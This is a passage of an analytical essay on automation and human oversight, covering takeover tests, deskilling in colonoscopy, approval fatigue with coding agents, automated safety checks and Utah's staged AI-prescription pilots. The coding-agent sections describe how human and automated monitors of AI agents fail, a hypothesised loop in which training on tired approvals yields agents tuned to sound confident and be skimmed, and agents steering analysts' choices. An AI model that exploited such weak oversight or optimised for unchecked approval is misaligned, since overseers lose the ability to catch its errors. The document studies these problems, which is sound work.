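| Performance after a failure | −0.34 | People did worse |

All four averages are in the predicted direction, although individual studies disagreed and some found no trade-off. The harm seemed most likely when the automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. This is a reason to automate the early stages of a task heavily and be more careful with the later ones.

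Tau uses only rankings, so it measures how consistently performance got worse, not how much worse it got. It could be the same whether people took two seconds longer to recover or wrecked the plant. A designer therefore can't use these figures to estimate how serious the consequences of a failure would be.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 studies included anyone other than students, and that one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Most of the other 14 used laboratory tasks that a student could learn in a few hours. Jamieson and Skraaning found little sign of a trade-off in the four studies that included non-students. But those studies are weak evidence against a trade-off, because one had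 only six participants and another had three for each degree of automation.

### The nuclear control-room study

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, then looked for the trade-off among experts. Their paper *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) uses data from licensed nuclear operators in a simulator of a whole plant.

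Nuclear crews do much of their work by following written procedures step by step. In this experiment, a computerised procedure system helped crews test the valves that relieve excess pressure. Eight crews did the work manually and with three increasing degrees of automation. Each time, one valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to close a second valve to block the leak. A further disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown made the stuck valve matter again, so the crew had to deal with it more than once.

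More automation made no significant difference to the crews' response time, task performance or workload. Their situation awareness rose, which is the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. But operators reported worse cooperation with the automation and more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased.

Wickens and colleagues argue that this was not a proper test, mainly because the valve failed while the procedure system kept working. A crew with good software might well handle a stuck valve better than one without it. The lumberjack effect is about what happens when the software itself stops working or gives wrong instructions.

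They also object to how the study measured awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. An operator can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. This is a strong objection to the claim that awareness rose, but it doesn't affect the finding that crews responded equally well.

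Another objection is that eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference. To address this, Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. They calculated that this gave them a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed, but they still found none on response time or task performance.

Finally, the study did not measure routine performance, so it could test only half of the trade-off. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a 2018 talk by the same two researchers, partly fills this gap with an earlier experiment at the French electricity company EDF. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. But most of the participants were engineers, they worked alone, and they were free to ignore the procedure system.

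The disagreement about the operators' opinions is harder to settle. Wickens and colleagues think the study should have given those opinions more weight, because the questions were directly about the problem in dispute. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that operators may simply have disliked unfamiliar software. Both could be right. A crew that feels out of the loop may compensate by working harder, and its performance would then not drop until it also had to attend to something else.

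### What counts as a failure

The argument about the stuck valve led to a wider argument about what researchers mean by a failure of automation. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that definitions can be too narrow or too broad, and they use three aviation incidents to challenge narrow definitions. In most experiments, researchers switch off an automatic function without explanation. Real failures are often more complicated. In the Boeing 737 Max crashes, for example, the software worked as programmed, but a faulty sensor gave it the wrong information.

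Mica Endsley, who had described the "automation conundrum", joined the dispute the same year. Endsley agreed with Jamieson and Skraaning that the valve problem represented many real failures. Slides hosted by the National Academies also list a stuck hydraulic valve as an automation failure. But Endsley endorsed the other main objections and added a new one, that after the first scenario, crews would have expected something to go wrong with a valve. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that even in later scenarios, many crews found the right solution late or not at all.

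*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that human-factors specialists should focus less on the kind of failure and more on how the interface shows a crew what the automation is doing, both when the automation has broken down and when it is working as designed. This is good advice for a designer, but it doesn't specify which failures an assessor should test.

For an assessor, the differences between the events matter more than the definition. If a plant component breaks while the software works, the test is whether the crew and software can handle a fault together. If the software stops, the test is whether the crew can manage without it. If the software gives a wrong instruction, the crew first has to notice the error. The nuclear study provides reassuring evidence about the first event but little evidence about the other two, and a control room needs to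 be ready for all three.

A railway experiment has the same limitation. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson's *Impact of Automation* tested six expert signallers from a large London signal box on a simulator that worked like their own workstations. Signallers decide which route each train takes. In the manual condition, they set every route themselves. With "auto-routes", they could set up fixed paths that trains followed automatically. The most automated system, automatic route setting, used the timetable to choose routes and decide which train went first.

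Each signaller worked for half an hour at each level. Halfway through, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station, so that signallers had to send trains around it. The simulator scored performance against the timetable, and signallers rated their workload every two minutes on a nine-point scale.

| | Manual | Auto-routes | Automatic route setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average performance score | 75.2% | 81.8% | 84.8% |
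| Workload before the closure | 4.40 | 3.31 | 1.77 |
| Workload after the closure | 5.52 | 4.37 | 3.69 |

Both kinds of automation clearly performed better than manual work. The most automated system also gave the most consistent scores, but its lead over auto-routes could be due to chance. Two of the six signallers did better with auto-routes. Balfe and colleagues conclude that the results favour automation, but that a middle level may offer much of the benefit at lower cost.

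Workload rose most steeply in the most automated condition, where signallers suddenly had to get involved. Earlier they had often sat back and watched. Over the whole run, they did this for an average of about six minutes in every 15, compared with 22 seconds in the manual condition. After the closure, they took control partly by placing electronic "reminders" on signals to stop the software from sending trains the wrong way. They could restrict the software without switching it off, so they kept its help for the rest of the area.

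The closure was in some ways more realistic than a sudden blackout, because the software couldn't always handle it correctly. But the software kept running. Balfe and colleagues could obtain only one score for each half-hour, so they don't know how well signallers did in just the period after the closure. They didn't measure situation awareness, because there was no validated tool for doing so in signalling.

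The lumberjack effect therefore has reasonable support in simple tasks performed by students, but its importance for professionals is unsettled. Wickens and colleagues themselves call its application to real workplaces an open issue. Endsley argues that the effect is probabilistic, so a few studies that don't find it cannot refute it, and that it depends on factors such as display design, training and competing tasks. If so, a designer can only find out whether a particular system has the problem by testing it.

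### A takeover test

Each objection in the dispute identifies something that designers should include in a good test. The participants should be the people who will do the job, working in their usual crews and with their usual other duties. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving research, found that drivers who turned to other tasks while the car drove knew less about the situation than in manual driving. A driver with nothing else to do in a simulator may look much more capable than the same driver on a long journey.

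In a test, the automation should work properly for long enough that people get used to it, ideally a whole shift. Then it should fail without warning. In some runs it could stop, and in others it could carry on with a wrong instruction or false sensor reading. People usually notice a second failure more readily than a first, so the assessor can test each crew's response to a surprise only once. Later failures can show how well crews recover when they are on their guard, but the assessor should report those results separately.

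The assessor should also measure the same crews using the same design while everything works, and compare the results with manual work or a less automated design. Without this baseline, nobody can tell whether a large gain in routine performance justifies a small loss in recovery, or whether a crew that did badly after the failure was already doing badly before it.

The most direct way to measure awareness is to pause the simulation, blank the screens and ask about the current state, with questions such as "Is this valve open?" or "Which train will reach the junction next?" *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) defends such measures against the criticism that awareness scores correlate poorly with performance. It cites Endsley's analysis of 243 studies, in which 89% of those using objective measures found that awareness predicted performance, with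 an average correlation of 0.46.

A correlation of 0.46 means that awareness accounts for about a fifth of the variation in performance (0.46² = 0.21). The questions help explain why a crew failed, but they can't replace watching the crew try to take over. They may also interrupt the crew or hint at what to look for, so it is safer to ask them in a different run from the one with the surprise failure.

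The assessor should define success in advance and base the time limit on the process. If a tank overflows four minutes after its controller stops, a crew that takes five minutes to regain control has failed. The assessor should also record when the crew notices the problem, understands its cause, and acts. Slides on a NASA website similarly distinguish failing to notice a problem from failing to understand it. A crew that notices too late may need an alarm. One that notices quickly but misidentifies the cause may need a better display, and one that identifies the cause but responds badly needs practice.

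Testing enough crews is the hardest requirement to meet. Suppose eight crews each face one surprise failure and six of them recover. The observed recovery rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 35% to 97%. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a design with 70% recovery from one with 95%, a company would need about 35 crews for each design. Most companies have fewer, so they may have to pool results with others that use the same system. They can also compare recovery times, which give more information than pass or fail results.

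### Comparing two designs

A design with worse recovery can still be the better choice if it fails less often or does much better in routine work. The calculation is:

expected yearly loss = routine losses + failures × (share recovered × cost of a recovered failure + share not recovered × cost of an unrecovered failure)

The figures in this example are invented. In Design A, modern software decides and acts. In Design B, a person decides after getting recommendations from older software that fails more often. A failure costs $10,000 if the crew recovers and $1 million if it doesn't.

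| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine losses per year | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Failures of the automation per year | 2 | 6 |
| Failures from which the crew recovers | 70% | 95% |
| Expected loss from failures | $614,000 | $357,000 |
| Total expected loss per year | $814,000 | $757,000 |

Design B does slightly better even though its software fails three times as often. Its crews fail to recover about 0.3 times a year (6 × 5%), compared with 0.6 times for Design A (2 × 30%). However, Design A would do better if its crews recovered from more than about 73% of failures, and a test with eight crews is too small to show whether they do.

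The cost of an unrecovered failure matters just as much. If it were $500,000, Design A would be cheaper, at $514,000 against $607,000. If it were $10 million, Design B would be far cheaper. The worse a failure could be, the more routine performance a designer should be willing to give up for better recovery. Average cost may also be a poor guide if a single accident would bankrupt the company or kill people.

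Training can also change which design costs less. If $50,000 a year of extra practice raised recovery in Design A from 70% to 80%, it would save $198,000 in expected failure losses. Design A's total cost would fall to $666,000, well below Design B's. A company should therefore include the training each design needs when comparing them, and keep paying for that training as long as it uses the design.

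### Losing the skill

People tested on a new system still remember how to work without it, so a takeover test at that stage is a poor guide to how they will do in three years. The best-known recent evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) guides a camera through the bowel to look for abnormalities such as adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. A higher adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, is associated with a lower risk of later cancer.

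*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. The study covered only colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists did without AI, and compared the three months before the centres introduced it with the three months after. The share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89).

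This result is worrying, and chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the study was observational, so the later patients may have differed from the earlier ones, and detection may have been changing for other reasons, including the season. Once a clinic has AI, the patients examined without it may also be an unusual group. A randomised study, in which some doctors got the AI and others didn't, would deal with most of these objections.

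Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have changed their habits rather than lost a skill. Three months is a short time for an experienced specialist to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Perhaps they scanned less actively because they expected the software to point things out. A change of habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but the Polish figures don't show which happened.

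A Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

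| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Once the AI was removed, neither they nor the experienced doctors differed significantly from their starting performance, after adjustment for differences between patients. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.12.

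The Norwegian result makes a loss as large as the Polish one less likely, but both results are compatible with a smaller loss. An odds ratio of 0.8, for example, lies inside both intervals. That would be a fall from 28% to about 24%, which would still matter for patients.

Differences between the studies may also explain the disagreement. The Norwegian trial ignored polyps under 5 millimetres. If AI made doctors less careful about small polyps in particular, the trial would have missed the effect. The trial's experienced doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without, so they may never have come to depend on AI. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the final phase, and three of them did no more than 25.

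Averages can also hide changes in individuals. One experienced Norwegian doctor fell from 36.1% before AI to 28.5% afterwards, while another rose from 14.3% to 27.7%. Each had only a few dozen or a few hundred patients, so much of this could be luck. To spot a doctor whose skill is slipping, a hospital will need records over a long period or a standard set of test cases.

The small amount of evidence from colonoscopy about people who learn with AI from the start is encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared endoscopists in Kraków who had trained with AI to others who had trained conventionally. The AI-trained group did better on quality measures in later examinations. The study included only six endoscopists, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

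*The generative paradox* (Trifonov and Levit, 2026) reviews several studies of other kinds of learning, with mixed results. In one field experiment, students with unrestricted AI did better at mathematics while they had it but worse after losing access. A tutor program with safeguards designed by teachers largely prevented the loss. In another study, software developers who had AI help while learning an unfamiliar programming library were later worse at understanding and debugging the code. But a carefully designed AI tutor produced large gains in undergraduate physics. Whether people learn seems to depend heavily on whether the AI leaves them some of the thinking to do.

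### Keeping people in practice

Real failures are too rare to prevent the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. If the automation fails once in 1,000 shifts and an operator works 200 shifts a year, they will have to take over about once every five years. A simulator session every three months would give them 20 rehearsals for each real failure.

Simulators can reproduce events that would be too dangerous to stage in a working plant, and they let crew members replay a mistake until they understand it. The railway simulator in Balfe's experiment is normally used to train new signallers and to assess and refresh experienced ones. Refresher sessions can also test whether people can take over, provided the trainers sometimes make the automation fail without warning and keep the results.

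People who walk into a simulator expect trouble, so simulator training is better at maintaining their ability to respond to a failure than their ability to notice one. It also covers only failures that somebody has thought of. Much nuclear training teaches crews to follow procedures, which may not prepare them for situations the procedures don't fit. Aviation has had similar gaps. The Flight Safety Foundation reported in 2012 that Dave McKenney, then director of pilot training programmes at the Air Line Pilots Association, had told a safety forum that not all crews had adequate training to handle automated systems, especially in demanding situations.

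Alternatively, people can do the real work by hand from time to time. This maintains their skills under normal conditions and gives them a fresh sense of how the system behaves, but performance is lower while the automation is off. In Balfe's experiment, manual work scored about ten points lower than the most automated system. If signallers worked manually for one shift in 20, the average score would fall by about half a point, which a railway might consider acceptable. It would naturally schedule those shifts for quiet periods.

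In medicine, switching off the AI for practice would put patients at risk. Among the inexperienced Norwegian doctors, AI raised the share of examinations with a polyp from 31.9% to 39.5%. If the whole difference came from the AI, switching it off for one patient in ten would mean missing polyps in about eight more patients per thousand, which would be hard to justify to those patients. Doctors could instead practise on recorded examinations, marking suspicious spots before seeing what the software had found. They wouldn't practise steering the camera this way, but they already do that themselves when the AI only marks the screen.

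None of these studies shows how often people need to practise. An organisation can find out by testing its own staff at different intervals after their last manual session. If recovery is still good after three months but poor after six, they should practise at least every three months. The organisation can take the required standard from the expected-loss calculation. In the example above, Design A stopped being worthwhile when recovery fell below 73%, so its owner would need to schedule practice before recovery got near that level.

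A company should test recruits separately from veterans who once ran the plant by hand. If it pools their results, the veterans' good scores will hide the recruits' poor ones until the veterans retire. Recruits may need months of manual work before refresher training can help them, because they don't yet have the skills it is meant to maintain.

### Counting ability when the work is divided

Designers usually judge a division of work by how well people and machines perform together now. Trifonov and Levit propose also judging it by what people can still do without the machine, an approach they call "developmental function allocation". Their argument is mainly about education, but it applies equally to control rooms and clinics. A design that raises today's output by 3% looks excellent by the first measure, but it may be terrible by the second if it leaves nobody able to run the plant in five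 years.

One proposal is to assess several abilities separately: understanding a result, justifying it, noticing errors, recovering from failures, and adapting to a new situation. An operator may be able to explain why a valve should be closed but fail to close it in time. The proposal also separates ability from authority, since an operator may spot a mistake but lack permission to override the software, or have full permission but not know what to do.

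Assessors can show that a skill has declined by comparing people's performance without the machine with their own earlier unaided performance, but to show that people missed a chance to learn, they need to compare them with similar people who learned another way. If workers perform better with AI and exactly as before without it, they haven't lost any skill, although a better arrangement might have taught them something. The Polish study tested for a decline in skill and the Kraków study for missed learning, so a good result for trainees in Kraków doesn't contradict a bad one for experienced doctors elsewhere in Poland.

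Trifonov and Levit make the proposal in a position paper and offer their predictions for others to test. The proposal also needs a limit, because preserving every skill would cancel much of the benefit of automation. They accept that people can hand over transcription or routine calculation without losing the ability that matters. For a safety system, the skills to keep are those people would need before help arrived or the system could stop safely.

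That list may be very short if stopping is easy. A clinic whose colonoscopy software breaks down can postpone most examinations until the next day, at some inconvenience to patients. Its doctors' unaided detection rate then matters mainly for emergencies and for checking the software. A designer who can add a safe way to stop may save more on training than the feature costs.

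## Adding better automation to a system already in use

Takeover tests and practice sessions prepare people for the system a company has today, but the software keeps changing. Each new version is a reason to ask what staff still need to do. A series of decisions that each look sensible can leave people with almost nothing to do, even though no manager planned it.

Suppose software decides insurance claims and staff review every decision. These figures are invented:

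| | Software's error rate | Claims per reviewer per day | Share of errors caught | Decisions changed | Errors reaching customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original software | 5% | 50 | 80% | 4% | 1% |
| First upgrade | 2% | 100 | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| Second upgrade | 1% | No reviewers | – | – | 1% |

After the first upgrade, reviewers come to trust the software, and the insurer doubles their caseload because there is less to correct. Reviewers now have half the time for each claim and less reason to expect a mistake, so they catch only half of the errors. When the second upgrade arrives, they are changing only one decision in 100, so the insurer moves them to other work.

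This may well be a good result, since customers are no worse off, with 1% of decisions wrong throughout, and the insurer has saved a lot of staff time. But the insurer no longer has anyone who would notice if a later version were worse, and it based its last step on a misleading figure, the share of decisions that reviewers change. That share is the software's error rate multiplied by the share of errors reviewers catch. An insurer that records only the changes cannot tell whether a figure of 1% means that the software is wrong 1% of the time and reviewers catch every error, or that it is wrong 10% of the time and they catch a tenth.

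### How users of coding agents gave up approving

The best-documented example is coding agents, which write, run and change software for a user. Early versions asked permission for nearly everything. A member of the team behind Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, recalls in an interview published by the programmer Simon Willison that they at first read every permission prompt very carefully and often refused. The team delegated more to the agent with each new model.

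Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports the same change in usage data. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.

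The longest turns also grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It rose smoothly across model releases, so better models were probably not the only cause. Anthropic suggests that users were also building trust and attempting more ambitious tasks. Among Anthropic's own employees, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

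Experience may not explain the whole rise in auto-approval. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may have taken a while to change the setting. The figures also cover only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing to delegate from the start. Tracking these users from their first session would show how much they changed.

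### Less oversight or a different kind?

In Anthropic's interpretation, experienced users have moved from approving each action (being in the loop) to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary (being on the loop). Anthropic's economic research offers some support. It found that the agent does more work per instruction when the person knows more about the subject, so delegation is not just a sign of ignorance or carelessness.

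The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of attention than it seems. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one and rarely needs to interrupt. Once they stop approving each action, interrupting becomes the main way to correct the agent, so interruptions could rise even if the person paid less attention overall. The reasons for interrupting are also mostly practical. In 32% of cases, users supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more guidance.

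Counting approvals and interruptions misses some oversight. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers oversaw agents in four ways: setting limits before the agent started, planning the work with it, watching it, and reviewing the results. The first two happen before there is anything to approve. The developers also took shortcuts, such as treating passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct, and Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that the developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

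Experienced users seem to oversee agents differently, but they also have fewer chances to stop an action before it happens. Whether this is worse depends on how much harm they fail to prevent, which the February study did not measure. Oversight is easier in software because people can test code and undo most changes. Only 0.8% of the actions Anthropic examined among its business customers' agents appeared irreversible. A lawyer or doctor, by contrast, may need as much expertise to check an agent's work as to do it.

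People's influence can also shrink while their formal role stays the same. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. The analysts still had the final say, so a record of who approved each decision would show no change in their role.

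The volume of agents' work adds to the problem. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have built tools to keep track of the agents, so the automation has created new work. Writing about this in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, the software engineer Hochstein (2026) makes the same point as Dekker and Woods, that automation changes people's work instead of just reducing it.

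People check a smaller share of what the system produces, but deciding which share to check can be demanding, and different people may end up doing it. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior positions made up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring. If that continues, fewer people will learn to judge code by writing it, which adds to the risk of deskilling.

### Automated review becomes the default

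Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that, from August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several individual and team plans would by default use an automated check instead of asking users to approve actions. Users could switch back. In October, the company announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps on those plans.

Before the new default, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users had at some point turned them off or told the agent not to ask again about a certain kind of command. The new default therefore replaced careful human review for some users and no review for others.

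Anthropic compared automated and manual review in two main ways. In a controlled experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and the researchers replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. The researchers also looked at real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, and counted those with serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for.

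| | Manual review | Automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands caught in the experiment | 13.6% | 89.0% |
| Flagged real sessions with serious unrequested harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |

Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, the automated check caught 937 and the testers caught 143. The automated check had missed only six of those 143. Adding a human reviewer like these testers to the automated check would therefore have raised the total caught to 943, or 89.6%, an improvement of 0.6 percentage points.

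Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention the more often they are asked to approve something. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, and shorter sessions would not have made the testers good reviewers, because even fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands.

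Developers protecting their own company's data would probably do better than testers with nothing to lose. The comparison of real sessions avoids this problem, but users chose their own mode, and the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the flagging picked up milder cases from one group than from the other, the comparison would be misleading. Anthropic also sells the product and gains if people use it for longer tasks. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is wide enough to leave little doubt that the automated check was better than inattentive approval.

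It is less clear how the automated check compares with careful manual approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published earlier in the year, called the check "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. In August, Anthropic still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What the approval rate and the output gain show

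Anthropic also reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts, and took this as a sign that many were approving them without careful review. But the approval rate alone is not enough evidence for this. Suppose three in every 100 prompts ask for something the user should refuse. A reviewer who refuses only those three approves 97% of prompts, and so does someone who refuses 3% at random and approves nearly all the requests that should be refused.

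A rising approval rate is just as ambiguous. The rate was 93% in March, and by August the agent may have been making fewer bad requests, users may have been paying less attention, or both. The experiment with the testers does show poor attention, because the researchers knew which command was dangerous and could count how many people approved it.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent proposed before starting work, so they were clearly willing to disagree when asked what they wanted done. This suggests that a person's time affects the result more when spent on plans than on commands. It doesn't prove that users neglected the commands, because a plan involves more matters of taste than a command does.

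The third figure is for output. Among companies on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, users who had adopted automated review produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). Automated review could easily have caused part of this increase, because developers who no longer have to wait at the keyboard to answer prompts can do something else. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. A similar feature from the software company Cursor interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats.

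However, selection could explain some or all of the gain, because these users chose the new mode. If they already produced ten pull requests a week while their colleagues produced eight, the gap was 25% before they switched. People may also switch to automated review just as they start a large project. A pull request may also be small or wrong, and somebody usually has to review it, so it isn't a finished improvement.

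Anthropic could get a better estimate by changing the default for a random half of teams and comparing the two halves, including people who switched back. It could measure how many changes were still in use a few months later, how long colleagues spent reviewing them, and how many faults they caused.

### Do agents weaken the oversight they rely on?

Mitchell and colleagues applied Bainbridge's argument about lost skills to AI agents. They think current designs weaken the oversight those designs rely on. A user has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is safe, correct and in line with a plan that keeps changing. The information they need arrives faster than they can read it.

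Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate agents. A tired user approves whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, so training on those approvals can produce agents that are more confident and easier to skim. The next user then finds even less reason to stop and check. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever the developer measures approval but wants careful approval. The loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues do not measure it in a working product.

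They group their remedies under six headings:

- **Friction at important moments.** Users record their own view before seeing the agent's, or have to verify a step before the agent can take a consequential action.
- **Better choice of decisions.** The agent has fixed limits within which it needs no approval, and presents related changes together. Automated checks handle whatever needs no judgement.
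- **Monitoring the reviewers.** The company watches for signs such as shorter reviews of more complex work, and plants known errors to see if people catch them.
- **Training.** Staff regularly do the task without AI, and learn to recognise when their attention is slipping.
- **Scheduling.** Reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long ones.
- **Job design.** The reviewer has the necessary expertise, does not benefit from approving the work, and has no output target that discourages checking.

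Monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and users may dislike systems that make them think harder. The remedies also take time. If a company adds breaks, rotations and mandatory checks to every routine command, it could lose most of what it gained from the agent.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They answer that people can assess search results at leisure, while an agent asks for permission in the middle of a plan already under way. They also consider the objection that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that an explanation helps only if people read and question it, which takes the same attention that long use of an agent wears down.

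Anthropic's experiment supports their diagnosis, since testers got worse as the prompts went on, but it suggests a different solution. If an automated check catches 89% of dangerous commands and does not get worse over a long session, a company may gain more from improving the check than from trying to keep people alert. Breaks might restore reviewers to their early-session performance, but that was only 17% in this experiment.

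The two positions overlap, because Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks and limits that spare people's attention. They would object to treating the check as a complete replacement for human review. An automated check can apply a rule about dangerous commands, but it may not detect that the user asked for the wrong thing or that the finished program is useless to its customers. A reasonable division is to automate the approval of routine commands and have people review plans, finished work and the few actions that would be hard to undo. The company should plant errors to test the automated check as well as the people, because once the prompts are gone, users have few other ways to notice if the check gets worse.

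### Introducing automation in stages

With coding agents, users reduced their own role first and the main measurements came later. A regulator can reverse that order by deciding in advance how much checking has to happen before the human role shrinks. Utah did this in October 2026, when it approved a one-year pilot in which software from the company Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne treatments that patients apply to the skin, as Sunil reported in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (2026). Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages:

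1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
2. Up to the 500th patient, a physician reviews each prescription after the software has issued it.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

In the first stage, the physician is in the loop and can prevent a mistake. In the second, the physician can correct a mistake, but the patient may already have used the cream. By the third, most patients get a prescription that no doctor sees, and the physician mainly judges whether the software as a whole still works.

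How much can 100 approvals reveal? If the software makes an error in a share *p* of cases, and each case is independent of the others, the chance of finding at least one error in *n* checked cases is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With an error rate of 1%, the chance that all 100 cases are correct is 0.99^100, or 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of finding an error. With an error rate of 0.1%, the chance of finding one is only about 10%.

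| Cases checked | Chance of finding an error if the rate is 1% | Chance of finding an error if the rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 250 | 92% | 22% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

Finding no errors in the first stage would therefore be only mildly reassuring. If a physician finds no errors in 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 cases with no errors found, that upper limit falls to about 0.6%.

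These figures assume that the physician recognises every error. If they notice only half, their chance of catching at least one error in 100 cases, at a 1% error rate, falls from 63% to 39%. The physician's fatigue matters here too, and planting a few errors would help to measure its effect.

The first patients may also differ from later ones. Suppose one patient in 100 is pregnant and should not use a certain cream. By the same formula, there is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 patients is pregnant, in which case the first stage would not test how the software treats pregnant patients. A better design would require a minimum number of checks for each important group of patients, or use test cases to fill the gaps.

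Whether 100 is enough depends on how much harm an error could cause. Many errors with an acne cream would irritate the skin, and the patient could stop using it. A state could reasonably tolerate one such error in 1,000 prescriptions. It should demand far more evidence for a drug that could cause a fatal bleed at the wrong dose.

Utah had already introduced automation in stages in an earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's software renews existing prescriptions. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, reports that a physician had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, about 10% of prescriptions would go to a random safety review. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot. State officials replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to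 Board Concerns* (2026). ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that six months later, Utah approved the acne pilot and two others, for prescription refills and for care plans in pelvic floor therapy.

The acne pilot requires fewer approvals in advance than the renewal pilot, even though a first prescription involves a diagnosis. The lower risk of acne creams may justify this. But if each new pilot starts from the last one's rules, requirements can loosen step by step, as with the insurer's caseloads. A regulator can guard against this by basing the number of checks on the harm an error could do, not on what it accepted last time.

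Sampling in the final stage detects large changes in the error rate well but small ones poorly. Suppose the software issues 200 prescriptions a week and a physician checks 20 of them. If the error rate is 0.1%, the software makes about one error every five weeks, but the sample includes one only about every 50 weeks, when a one-year pilot would be nearly over. If a faulty update raised the rate to 2%, the sample would include an error about every two and a half weeks.

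### What to record, and when to restore closer review

An organisation that reduces human review needs enough information to discover that it was wrong. It should keep records of:

- every decision the software makes, with the version of the software and the information it had
- whether a person reviewed the decision before it took effect, afterwards or not at all
- how long each review took and how many cases the reviewer had that day
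- every change a reviewer made, and why
- how many planted errors the reviewers caught
- what happened afterwards, including complaints and injuries, for cases that nobody reviewed as well as those that somebody did

The last record is the easiest to neglect but may be the most useful. If patients with unchecked prescriptions return with side effects more often than similar patients whose prescriptions a physician approved, the reviews helped even if physicians rarely changed a prescription.

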